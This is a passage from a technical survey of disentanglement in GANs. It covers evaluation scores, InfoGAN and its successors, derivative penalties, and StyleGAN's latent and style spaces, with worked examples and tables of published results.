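Outside synthetic data, nobody has a list of the true factors, so a practical score has to work without one. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, proposed a score based on how much the image changes as each coordinate varies, as judged by a network trained on photographs. They rotated the axes of a code that had one coordinate for wall colour and another for floor colour. The coordinates stayed independent at every angle, but the total change was lowest when each axis controlled only one of the two colours. By this measure, the image changes less along a traversal that alters one property at a time than along one that alters two.

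Traversal perceptual length (TPL) moves each latent coordinate from −4 to 4 in 50 small steps, adds up the perceptual distances between neighbouring images, and averages the totals over many starting codes. It then sums the coordinate averages that exceed a threshold. A lower score is better. TPL requires only a generator, so it works for a plain GAN.

Zhu and colleagues tested TPL on 1,800 dSprites VAEs released by Locatello's team. Its rank correlation was 0.44 with DCI and only 0.15 with the β-VAE score. A model can get a good TPL without being well disentangled if it encodes just a few factors, because its traversals are then short. Among models with more than four active coordinates, the correlations rose to 0.72 and 0.45. TPL is thus a fair guide to which of several models is better disentangled, at least on simple shapes, provided one first checks that the models encode similar amounts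 of information.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, account for differences between seeds. One of their two tools varies one coordinate of a VAE at a time and records in a table how much each output feature changes. A factor may land on coordinate 3 in one run and coordinate 7 in the next, so they train the model several times, match the coordinates across runs, and average the tables. Their latent space separation index (LSSI) summarizes the result as one number that measures how far different coordinates affect different features. In tests on seven tabular and image datasets, it agreed well with the scores that use known factors. The method is designed for VAEs and uses the encoder to choose the range over which each coordinate varies, so a GAN version would need another way to set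 the ranges.

TPL rests on the assumption that properties people can name are perceptually simple, and LSSI on the assumption that separate factors affect separate features. Neither assumption determines which factors a user wants. Zhu and colleagues give the example of colour, which can be described by red, green and blue levels or by hue, saturation and brightness. Both sets of factors are sensible, and unlabelled data don't show which one a user has in mind.

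## Training a GAN to use a disentangled code

The GAN objective does not reward a generator for assigning one factor to each coordinate, and the impossibility theorem rules out a general guarantee for any method that learns from images alone. Between 2016 and 2022, several groups nonetheless added terms to the objective that favour disentangled codes. Most of this work builds on InfoGAN.

### How InfoGAN works

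Chen and colleagues split the generator's input into noise z and a code c, so the generator computes G(z, c). The noise supplies detail that the designer doesn't plan to control. The code is a short list of independent variables whose types the designer picks in advance, such as one ten-way category and two numbers between −1 and 1.

This split changes nothing by itself, because the generator can satisfy the discriminator while ignoring c. Chen and colleagues therefore reward mutual information between the code and the image, I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x), where H(c|x) is the uncertainty about the code that remains once the image is known. The objective becomes

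$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\, I(c;\, G(z,c))$$

where λ sets the weight of the reward. If the generator ignores c, the image gives no clue to the code and I is zero.

Computing I directly would require P(c|x), the exact probability of each code given an image, and for a neural network generator nobody can calculate that. Chen and colleagues instead train another network, Q(c|x), which guesses the code from the image. The mutual information then splits into three terms:

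$$I = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot|x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|x)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim P(c|x)}\big[\log Q(c'|x)\big]$$

The middle term is a KL divergence, which measures how far Q's estimates are from the true probabilities. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on I.

The last term still averages over codes drawn from the unknown P(c|x). But drawing an image and then a code that could have produced it gives the same pairs, equally often, as drawing a code first and generating an image from it. Training can therefore draw c, generate x, and check how much probability Q gives to the c that was actually used:

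$$L_I(G,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c),\; x\sim G(z,c)}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;\,G(z,c))$$

Training updates both G and Q to raise this bound, so Q learns to predict the code from a generated sample and G learns to produce samples that make this prediction more accurate.

For a code with ten equally likely categories, H(c) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If the generator ignores the code, the best Q can do is give each category a probability of 0.1. The average log probability is then −2.30 and the bound is 0. If Q always gives 0.9 to the right category, the bound is 2.30 + ln 0.9 ≈ 2.20. If Q always gives the right category a probability of 1, the bound reaches its maximum of 2.30 and equals the mutual information. When Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN on handwritten digits, the bound climbed quickly to about 2.30. They also trained an ordinary GAN with a Q network, without rewarding the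 generator for raising the bound, and found little information about the code in its images.

The method adds almost no computation, because in most experiments Q shares all its convolutional layers with the discriminator. For a ten-way categorical variable, Q outputs ten probabilities. For a continuous variable, it outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, so the reward depends mainly on the squared error of the prediction.

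### What InfoGAN found, and how its results were chosen

The generator for handwritten digits took 74 inputs: ten for the category, two for the continuous variables, and 62 for noise. Changing the category usually changed which digit appeared, while one continuous variable rotated the digit and the other changed its width. The digits still looked sensible when Chen and colleagues varied the continuous variables from −2 to 2, twice the range used in training.

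When each category was assigned to a digit, the code classified digits with a 5% error rate, using labels only for the assignment. The bound alone doesn't explain this result, because it reaches 2.30 for any division of the images into ten groups that Q can tell apart, such as five slants for each of two families of shapes. The data and the networks must have made digit type an easy division to learn.

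On rendered 3D faces, InfoGAN found codes for horizontal pose, elevation, lighting and face width. On chairs it found rotation and width, and on photographs of house numbers it found lighting and the digits next to the central one. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, categorical codes captured pose, glasses, hairstyle and emotion. Chen and colleagues judged what each code controlled by looking at traversals.

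For the faces and chairs, InfoGAN was trained five times for each factor, and the paper shows the run that most resembled earlier results from a method with labels. Settings also differed between factors. For the chairs, λ on the continuous code was 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width. The faces shown therefore come from several trained networks, and the figures give no evidence that one network offers all four controls. Choosing the runs also required knowing which factors to look for, and a user with a new dataset would not know this.

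### An informative code can still mix factors

InfoGAN rewards a code that can be recovered from the image, which is a weaker requirement than one meaning per coordinate. Generator B, which rotates its code by 45 degrees before drawing a stroke, meets this requirement perfectly. To draw a stroke with a tilt of 10 degrees and a width of 2.5 pixels, generator A needs the code (1, 1) and B needs (1.41, 0). Either code can be calculated exactly from the tilt and width, so the mutual information is the same for both generators, even though B's first coordinate changes tilt and width together.

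*InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil et al., 2019) also points out, in general terms, that a fully entangled continuous code can have infinite mutual information with the image.

InfoGAN still works better than this suggests. Lin and colleagues attribute that to the restricted form of Q, which models each coordinate as a separate normal distribution. They say the standard deviation is fixed at one, although the InfoGAN paper's appendix says the network outputs it. With a fixed standard deviation, maximising the bound means minimising the summed squared error of the guesses. Rotating a code and the guesses together leaves that sum unchanged, so for normally distributed codes the restriction cannot favour A over B. It may help with InfoGAN's continuous codes, which are uniform between −1 and 1, because rotating them would push some values out of range.

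InfoGAN's published scores also vary widely with how carefully people trained it. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes with known factors, earlier papers reported a FactorVAE score of 0.59 for InfoGAN, well below the best VAEs. Lin and colleagues raised the score to 0.82, level with those VAEs, by changing the adversarial loss, the learning rates and the types of code, and by adding a technique that stabilises the discriminator. A new method that beats the 0.59 version may therefore score higher because of better training.

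| Method, on dSprites | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, from earlier papers | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| InfoGAN, retrained | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| IB-GAN | 0.80 | 0.67 | not given |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| InfoGAN-CR, one model chosen without labels | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| FactorVAE, its highest DCI setting | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Lin and colleagues compiled these figures from their own runs and from other papers. InfoGAN-CR is clearly ahead on the FactorVAE score, which can give a perfect result to a rotated code. On DCI and MIG, which penalise rotation, the FactorVAE model scores higher than InfoGAN-CR unless one selects the best InfoGAN-CR model.

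### Training coordinates to have recognisable effects

InfoGAN-CR adds a contrastive regulariser to InfoGAN. The generator makes two images whose codes share one randomly chosen coordinate and differ in the others, and a third network, H, tries to work out which coordinate they share. Both H and the generator train to make this easy:

$$\min_{G,H,Q}\max_D \; L_{adv} - \lambda L_{Info} - \alpha L_c, \qquad L_c = \mathbb{E}\big[\log H_i(x,x')\big]$$

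Here i is the shared coordinate and H_i is the probability that H assigns to i. For k coordinates and the best possible H, L_c equals a measure of how different the k kinds of pair are, minus log k. Raising L_c therefore pushes the coordinates towards effects that are easy to tell apart.

Two coordinates can have easily distinguished effects even if each effect is a mixture of factors. In pairs from generator B that share the first coordinate, a certain sum of tilt and width is the same in both images, and an ideal H could learn to detect this. It would identify the shared coordinate every time for both A and B, so the term has the same value for the two generators. Any benefit from the term must therefore depend on what a real network learns easily. The training schedule fits this explanation. It begins with pairs whose other coordinates differ by at least 1.9, on a scale from −1 to 1, and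 later drops that requirement. Lin and colleagues found that the schedule raised scores significantly.

The regulariser also depends on the InfoGAN term. Without that term, the generator collapsed to a few kinds of image and scored poorly. Adding the regulariser to a FactorVAE had no visible effect, and adding the FactorVAE's independence penalty to InfoGAN-CR lowered its score.

Even with the regulariser, an occasional run disentangled badly and never recovered. Lin and colleagues first reported a FactorVAE score of 0.90 on dSprites from 12 runs, then lowered it to 0.88 after 50. Their method ModelCentrality is meant to choose a good run without labels. It assumes that well-disentangled models resemble each other. It treats one model's code as the truth, scores another model's encoder against it, repeats this for all pairs, and selects the model most similar to the rest. This would fail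 if most runs learned the same mixture of factors, but on dSprites it raised the score from 0.88 to 0.92. On the teapot images it chose a model with a FactorVAE score of 1.00, a DCI of 0.75 and a MIG of 0.53.

In preliminary experiments, existing methods failed on teapots that could turn to any 3D orientation, as expected, since 3D rotations do not split into separate factors. They also failed on shapes whose positions varied by distance and angle from a centre.

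*Disentangling GAN with One-Hot Sampling and Orthogonal Regularization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces OOGAN, which alternates during training between ordinary codes, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and codes in which one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. For the second type, Q predicts which coordinate is 1, and both Q and the generator are trained to reduce a cross-entropy loss (minus the log of the probability that Q gives to the correct coordinate). This discourages the generator from spreading one feature over several coordinates. As with InfoGAN-CR, though, the loss can be low even when a single coordinate changes several features, as long as each coordinate's effect is distinct.

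OOGAN also redesigns the generator, because a generator can easily come to rely on a noise vector of about a hundred numbers instead of a code of about ten. On CelebA, InfoGAN started to learn a coordinate for glasses but lost it later in training. In OOGAN the code sets the coarse layout of the image, and noise enters later, through a mask computed from the code. Finally, OOGAN gives Q a separate group of filters for each coordinate and penalizes similarity between filters.

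OOGAN reached a FactorVAE score of 0.81 on dSprites, below the retrained InfoGAN. Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of each of OOGAN's changes on CelebA, using their own score for how much images differ when different coordinates are high. InfoGAN scored 2.39 and OOGAN 2.77. OOGAN's score fell to 2.44 without the one-hot codes, 2.65 without the filter penalty and 2.69 without the new generator. The score measures variety, so it cannot show whether each coordinate changes only one property.

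### Limiting the information in the code

InfoGAN only ever pushes information up. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *IB-GAN*, add a limit, following the information bottleneck principle that a good representation keeps what it needs and little else. (The year is that of a later posting. The paper dates from the 2021 AAAI conference, and Lin and colleagues cite a 2018 manuscript.)

IB-GAN inserts a small network between the random input z and the generator. For each z, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every coordinate of an intermediate code r, draws r from those bell curves, and passes r to the generator. Another network guesses z from the image, as Q does in InfoGAN. The new penalty measures how far the bell curves are from a standard normal. For each coordinate it is

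$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1, whatever z is. Such a coordinate says nothing about z. An image made from r cannot contain more information about z than r does, so this penalty also caps the information in the image. A weight β sets its strength. With β = 0 the method reduces to InfoGAN, and if β is too large, r carries no information at all. The best results came with β between about 0.07 and 0.21.

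During training on dSprites, the coordinates of r started to carry information at different times, as others had seen in β-VAEs. In a traversal, the coordinates captured all five factors. IB-GAN's FactorVAE score averaged 0.80 over ten seeds, compared with 0.61 for InfoGAN and 0.40 for a plain GAN with otherwise similar networks. When the shapes also varied in colour, the scores were 0.79, 0.55 and 0.35.

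Jeon and colleagues attribute IB-GAN's disentanglement to its standard normal target, which encourages independent coordinates. Simon and colleagues' work on VAEs suggests another cause, since IB-GAN's normal distributions, like those in VAEs, have a separate variance for each coordinate and no correlations between coordinates. Testing IB-GAN with distributions that allow correlations would help decide between the explanations.

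### Penalising the way coordinates combine

Some methods leave out the guessing network and constrain the generator's derivatives instead. *The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) is based on the idea that the effect of one coordinate shouldn't depend on the value of another. For a single output of G, this dependence is the second derivative H_ij = ∂²G/∂z_i∂z_j, an entry of the Hessian matrix. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all entries with i ≠ j, and for an image it is the largest such sum over all outputs.

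Computing the whole Hessian at every training step would be slow. Peebles and colleagues therefore use random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the identity

$$\mathrm{Var}_v\big(v^T H v\big) = 2\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} H_{ij}^2$$

With two coordinates, vᵀHv is H₁₁ + H₂₂ + 2H₁₂ when the entries of v have the same sign and H₁₁ + H₂₂ − 2H₁₂ when they differ. The diagonal part is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the variance, which is 4H₁₂², as the formula says. To estimate vᵀHv, one runs the generator at three nearby points:

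$$v^T H v \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\big[G(z+\epsilon v) - 2G(z) + G(z-\epsilon v)\big]$$

Two random vectors per step were usually enough, and the code takes about seven lines.

This condition does not stop coordinates from mixing factors when the output is a linear function of the code, because all the second derivatives are then zero. With tilt and width as the outputs, generators A and B both get a penalty of zero. The penalty may still favour one set of axes in a real network, where it acts on the outputs of many nonlinear layers, but Peebles and colleagues rightly call it a weak prior.

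The Hessian Penalty fine-tuned ProGAN, a GAN that starts with small images and works up to larger ones, on a mixture of shoe photographs and outline drawings of shoes. With the penalty, one of the 12 coordinates produced drawings at negative values and photographs at positive values, which no coordinate of the original ProGAN did. On rendered scenes with four factors, six coordinates had almost no effect on the image. This is useful if the number of factors is unknown, but a coordinate with no effect has zero second derivatives, so making coordinates inactive is also an easy way to lower the penalty. On scenes with two objects, a single coordinate changed both colours, although the colours vary independently in the data.

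Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, use first derivatives instead. Their method, OroJaR, requires the changes caused by different coordinates to be perpendicular. If j_{d,i} is the change in the output of layer d per unit of coordinate i, the loss is

$$L_J = \sum_{d}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(j_{d,i}^{T}\, j_{d,j}\big)^2$$

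They estimate it with the same random vectors v, as the variance of the squared length of J_d v. They approximate J_d v from the change in the layer's output after a small step εv, as [G_d(z + εv) − G_d(z)]/ε.

This loss does separate A from B. In A, the first coordinate changes tilt and width by (10, 0) and the second by (0, 0.5), so their dot product is 0. In B, the changes are (7.07, 0.35) and (−7.07, 0.35), and their dot product is about −49.9. But the loss differs only because tilt has a much larger numerical effect than width. If the two effects were equal, B's changes would also be perpendicular and the loss would be zero for both. Local isometry has the same ambiguity.

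Wei and colleagues compared the methods on ProGAN with 12 input coordinates, using the variation predictability (VP) score, which relies on a classifier that predicts which coordinate changed between two images. They included SeFa, which finds directions from the first layer of a trained generator without retraining it.

| Method | Shoes: VP | Shoes: FID | One object: VP | One object: FID | Two objects: VP | Two objects: FID |
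|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 15.5 | 10.8 | 27.2 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| InfoGAN | 15.6 | 10.4 | 28.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 4.2 |
| SeFa on ProGAN | 24.1 | 10.8 | 58.4 | 3.8 | 30.9 | 5.5 |
| Hessian penalty | 28.6 | 17.3 | 71.3 | 6.1 | 42.9 | 7.1 |
| OroJaR | 32.3 | 16.1 | 76.9 | 4.9 | 48.8 | 10.7 |

OroJaR has the highest VP on all three datasets, and InfoGAN barely improves on plain ProGAN. SeFa achieves much of the gain on the single-object scenes without changing image quality, but on the two-object scenes it stays close to the baseline. VP has the same limitation as the contrastive task, since a classifier can learn to recognise a consistent mixture of factors.

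### Tying controls to parts of the image

Another approach is to restrict where each coordinate can act. Zhu and colleagues gave each coordinate a mask, made of a few soft rectangles, and let the coordinate alter the image features only inside that mask. A coordinate for a fringe should then affect only the top of the face.

The method combines the masks with a loss that encourages simple changes. The generator makes two images whose codes differ in one coordinate, and another network estimates both codes from the images. For the changed coordinate, the loss adds the squared errors of the two estimates. For each of the others, it averages the two estimates and squares the error of the average. If the true value is 0 and the estimates are 0.3 and −0.3, the loss is 0.18 for a changed coordinate and 0 for an unchanged one. The generator therefore reduces the loss most by making the change that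 each coordinate causes easy for the network to recognise.

Without the masks, the model had a FactorVAE score of 0.84 on dSprites. The masks lowered this to 0.81, presumably because a shape that can appear anywhere has no fixed region. The masks helped on faces, where the features are always in roughly the same places.

*Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2022) imposes a similar constraint inside the generator. Training makes each filter in a chosen middle layer produce the same visual concept in every image, without concept labels. A user can then edit a concept by changing the output of its filters. The method applies to several types of GAN and suits features that occupy one region, such as a mouth. Pose and lighting affect most of the picture, so a filter for one region is unlikely to control them.

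### The cost in image quality, and the scale of the tests

The derivative penalties usually make images worse. On the shoe images, adding the Hessian penalty when training ProGAN from scratch raised the FID from 14.0 to 21.2. Fine-tuning with the penalty gave 17.3, while the same amount of extra training without it gave 10.8. Peebles and colleagues had to phase the penalty in over 100,000 to a million steps, because otherwise the generator sometimes collapsed. A generator whose output doesn't depend on its input satisfies the penalty perfectly, so some conflict with image quality is inherent.

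Image quality suffers less with the methods based on information. InfoGAN-CR's image quality hardly changed at a low weight and fell at higher ones. IB-GAN had a better FID than a plain GAN on both CelebA (7.4 against 8.4) and chairs (25.5 against 27.9). At least on simple datasets, these figures are evidence against the claim by Liu and colleagues that starting generation from IB-GAN's short code severely hurts quality.

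Most of these experiments used small images. InfoGAN's faces were 32 pixels wide, dSprites images are 64, the ProGAN tests used 128, and OOGAN went up to 256 on CelebA. Zhu and colleagues used the largest images, 512 by 512 pixels, when they tested their model on FFHQ, a set of varied face photographs. Traversal perceptual length (lower is better) fell from 33.4 for an InfoGAN baseline to 18.7 with both additions, but FID worsened from 11.0 to 13.5. On CelebA, traversal length fell from 10.9 to 8.1 and FID stayed at 6.0. The settings differ, but an FID of 13.5 is clearly worse than those of StyleGAN2 and R3GAN on face photographs.

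Peebles and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested their derivative penalties on ImageNet using BigGAN, a large generator, with its weights frozen. Each group learned a set of perpendicular latent directions by minimising its penalty. They found directions for zoom, rotation and colour in images of golden retrievers and churches, though extreme zooms sometimes also changed the background. These experiments cannot show whether a large generator trained with either penalty would keep its image quality.

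StyleGAN2, a leading generator, already trains with a relative of OroJaR called the path length penalty, which is meant to improve the images. Wei and colleagues note that it also implicitly pushes the effects of different coordinates to be perpendicular and equal in size. Rotating the code makes no difference when the effects are like this, so the penalty makes the latent space smoother without favouring any particular axes.

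## Controls inside the generator: StyleGAN's spaces, channels and units

Unlike the derivative penalties, StyleGAN improved both the controls and the images by changing the generator's architecture. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) kept the discriminator and the loss function unchanged and changed only how the code enters the generator.

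### From Z to W to styles

In a traditional generator, the code is the input to the first layer, and a stack of convolutional layers turns it into an image. Each layer outputs a set of feature maps, also called channels. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly a learned pattern is present at each location. The first maps have 4×4 locations, and the last have the same resolution as the image.

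StyleGAN's convolutions start from a block of learned numbers that is the same for every image. The code z, a list of 512 random numbers, goes through a separate mapping network f, whose eight fully connected layers output another 512 numbers, w = f(z). Z is the space of all z, and W is the space of all w.

Each of the 18 convolutional layers has its own learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that turns w into a style. For every feature map, the style contains a scale y_s and a shift y_b, which act through an operation called adaptive instance normalization:

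$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here x_i is a feature map, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over all locations. Suppose a map has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and the style gives a scale of 3 and a shift of 1. A location with the value 6 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it becomes 3·1 + 1 = 4. The map keeps its spatial pattern, but its mean and standard deviation now depend only on the style. The next layer normalizes its maps again, so each style affects only one convolution before the next style replaces it. Karras and colleagues expected this to tie each style to particular aspects of the image.

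The generator also adds fresh random noise to every location after each convolution. Changing the noise moves individual hairs and alters reflections in the eyes, but does not change pose or identity. On the FFHQ face photographs, FID fell from 5.25 for a well-tuned traditional generator to 4.40 for the full StyleGAN.

### Mixing two codes at different layers

Each layer reads w separately, so different layers can read different codes. Style mixing uses one code up to a chosen layer and another code after it. Karras and colleagues copied groups of styles from face B into face A:

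| Layers copied from B | What face A takes from B |
|---|---|
| Coarse (4×4 to 8×8) | pose, general hairstyle, face shape, glasses |
| Middle (16×16 to 32×32) | smaller facial features, hairstyle, open or closed eyes |
| Fine (64×64 to 1024×1024) | mainly colour scheme and fine texture |

On bedrooms, the coarse layers set the camera viewpoint, the middle layers selected the furniture, and the fine layers dealt with colours and materials.

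Mixing works better if the generator is trained with it, so Karras and colleagues made a share of the training images from two codes instead of one. Without mixed training images, mixing four codes at test time raised FID from 4.42 to 17.41. When 90% of training images used two codes, FID rose only from 4.40 to 9.03. This is still a large loss of quality, so the layers remain partly dependent on each other.

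The sizes of the convolutions partly explain why different layers control different features of the image. He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025), in *Generative Fields*, calculated how much of a 256-pixel image one location in a StyleGAN2 feature map can influence. The region is 251 pixels wide for an 8×8 layer, 59 for a 32×32 layer and 11 for a 128×128 layer. A late layer therefore can't turn a head, because each of its locations influences too small a region. It can still recolour the whole image, because a style scales a feature map everywhere at once. The calculation gives an upper limit on the size of the shapes a layer can control, but doesn't show which factors the layer learns.

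A group of layers is also an imprecise control, because it usually holds several factors. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) estimated how much information each of 16 layers carries about a factor after accounting for the other factors. Layers 6 to 8 carried information about both gloss and painting style, so swapping all three would change both. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues, 2022) examines StyleGAN3, a redesign whose images shift and rotate cleanly. Changing the code for its second layer rotates the face, but also changes the face's shape and eyes.

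### Why a fixed input distribution bends the code

Karras and colleagues argued that W should be less entangled than Z. Suppose a training set includes women with short and long hair and men with short hair, but no men with long hair. If Z were disentangled, one coordinate would control masculinity and another hair length. But Z has a fixed distribution in which the coordinates are independent and each is positive half the time, so a quarter of all codes would be positive on both and produce long-haired men. The discriminator would reject those images because the training set contains none.

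To match the data, the generator has to turn those codes into something else, such as long-haired women, which curves the mapping from codes to properties. If a user starts from a short-haired man and moves along the hair coordinate, the man will at some point become a woman.

The mapping network determines the distribution of W, which is not fixed in advance. The network can leave the region for long-haired men empty, so that hair length and masculinity each follow a straight direction in the rest of the space. This can undo much of the warping that Z requires.

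This explains why W can be less warped, but not why training should make it so. Karras and colleagues hypothesized that training does this because realistic images are easier to generate from a disentangled code. In the terms of Locatello and colleagues, this is an inductive bias, and the objective itself doesn't reward disentanglement. Straightening the space also doesn't ensure that each axis controls a single factor. Generator B's space has no curves, but because the generator rotates its code by 45 degrees, each coordinate still changes both tilt and width.

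The generator is never trained to produce images from the empty corner, so a user who moves into it gets an extrapolation. Karras and colleagues acknowledged that W may contain regions the generator renders badly, even on a straight line between two good codes. They also noted that synthetic datasets built for disentanglement research don't reveal this problem, because they contain every combination of factors equally often.

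Two other observations fit the idea that W is simpler than Z. Karras and colleagues averaged all w, which gives an average-looking face, and reflected individual codes through that average. Viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring and hair length often flipped to their opposites, as one would expect if each varied roughly linearly around the average. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) summarises a study in which Choi and colleagues counted the directions in which codes vary locally. The count fell through the mapping network and was lowest in W. Having few directions is convenient for a user, but it doesn't guarantee that each one changes a single factor.

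### Measuring the difference: path length and separability

StyleGAN has no encoder and no known factors of variation, so the standard disentanglement scores don't apply directly. Karras and colleagues devised two measures, one that needs only a generator and another that also needs attribute classifiers.

Perceptual path length measures how much the image changes during a small step between two codes. The evaluator draws two random codes, picks a random point t on the path between them, and generates images at t and at t + ε, with ε = 0.0001. A network fitted to human judgements of similarity gives the distance d between the two images. In W, the measure is

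$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\Big(g\big(\text{lerp}(w_1, w_2; t)\big),\; g\big(\text{lerp}(w_1, w_2; t+\epsilon)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where g is the part of the generator after the mapping network and lerp is a point on the straight line between the codes. Dividing by ε² is correct because d grows with the square of the step. The measure averages 100,000 such steps, on images cropped to the face. Paths in Z follow an arc instead of a line, since codes there lie close to a sphere. If features that neither end has appear in the middle of a path, the path is long. A second version takes steps only at the ends of the path, which avoids the untrained regions of W.

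Linear separability measures whether a flat boundary can divide codes by attribute. Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 images, labelled them with a classifier for an attribute such as glasses, and dropped the half about which the classifier was least confident. They fitted a linear boundary to the remaining codes and calculated the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty about the classifier's label Y given the side of the boundary X. The score combines 40 attributes:

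$$\text{separability} = \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i \mid X_i)\Big)$$

A perfect score is 1, and lower is better on both measures. These are the results on FFHQ:

| Generator | Space | Mapping layers | FID | Path length, full | Path length, ends | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 0 | 5.25 | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional | Z | 8 | 4.87 | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
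| Traditional | W | 8 | 4.87 | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 0 | 5.06 | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based | W | 1 | 4.60 | 219.9 | 209.4 | 6.81 |
| Style-based | W | 2 | 4.43 | 217.8 | 199.9 | 6.25 |
| Style-based, no noise or mixing | W | 8 | 4.88 | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| Style-based, noise but no mixing | W | 8 | 4.42 | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
| Full StyleGAN | W | 8 | 4.40 | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

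The gain in separability comes from the mapping network, since the style-based generator scores 9.88 without it, barely better than the traditional one. Most of the gain in path length comes from the noise inputs. Without them, the full path length in W is 446.2, worse than in the traditional generator's Z. A generator without noise has to derive the position of every hair from the code, so small steps in the code probably rearrange fine detail as well.

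The most striking row is the traditional generator with a mapping network added. Its images improved and its W became more separable, but the separability score of its Z worsened from 10.78 to 170.29. It seems that once the generator can separate the factors of variation in W, nothing limits the entanglement of Z.

That jump is large partly because the score is an exponential. With natural logarithms, scores of 170.29, 10.78 and 3.79 correspond to average uncertainties of 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03 per attribute, compared with 0.69 for guessing an evenly split attribute. By this measure, most attributes are fairly separable even in the worst Z, although this is partly because difficult images were dropped and some attributes are rare.

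Liu and colleagues objected that path length measures only how linear the changes are, so it cannot detect whether one smooth change mixes several factors. It also fails by giving the best possible score to a coordinate that changes nothing.

Stroke generators A and B illustrate the objection. They have the same path length, because rotating all the codes gives the same random pairs and the same paths between them. The rotation does not change separability either, since a rotated flat boundary is still flat. Separability also scores each attribute on its own, so two attributes that share one boundary can both get perfect scores even though no move across the boundary changes only one of them. Both measures are therefore useful for detecting warping, which makes single directions unreliable, but are of little use for judging whether a direction changes only one factor.

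During training, path lengths rose slowly while FID kept improving. Karras and colleagues interpreted this as a trade-off in which the images improve but the latent code becomes more entangled, and left open whether it could be avoided. They suggested penalising path length during training, which StyleGAN2 later did.

How much the warping matters also depends on how a user moves through the space. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) used gradients to move codes towards a target attribute in a StyleGAN2-ADA trained on iris images. Image quality and preservation of the iris's identity did not differ significantly between Z and W, though the search reached the target faster in W. A gradient-based method can change direction at each step, so it depends less on straight directions than a method that adds one fixed vector.

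### StyleSpace: one number per feature map

The styles themselves form a third space. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, called it StyleSpace, or S, and studied it in StyleGAN2. That generator drops the shifts and keeps one scale per channel, which it applies to the weights of the convolution. For 1024-pixel images, the spaces compare as follows:

| Space | Numbers | What they are |
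|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | the random input |
| W | 512 | the mapped code, shared by all layers |
| W+ | 9,216 | a separate mapped code for each of 18 layers |
| S | 9,088 | 6,048 scales for feature maps and 3,040 for the layers that convert maps to colour |

All layers normally receive the same w, and the maps from w to the styles are affine, so the styles of ordinary images occupy only a flat, 512-dimensional slice of S. Changing one style channel usually gives a combination of styles that no w could have produced. Moderate changes still give natural-looking images, which is a little surprising.

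Wu and colleagues compared the spaces using DCI, which measures whether each coordinate corresponds to one attribute and each attribute to one coordinate. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes with enough positive and negative examples, and for each one used only the 2% of faces with the most positive scores and the 2% with the most negative. Alaluf and colleagues repeated the analysis for two versions of StyleGAN3, one trained on faces aligned to a standard position and the other on unaligned faces.

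| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2 | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
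| StyleGAN3, unaligned | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The order is the same in all three generators, and W is more entangled in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2. The replication is not fully independent, because all three StyleSpace authors worked on it and it used the same kind of classifiers.

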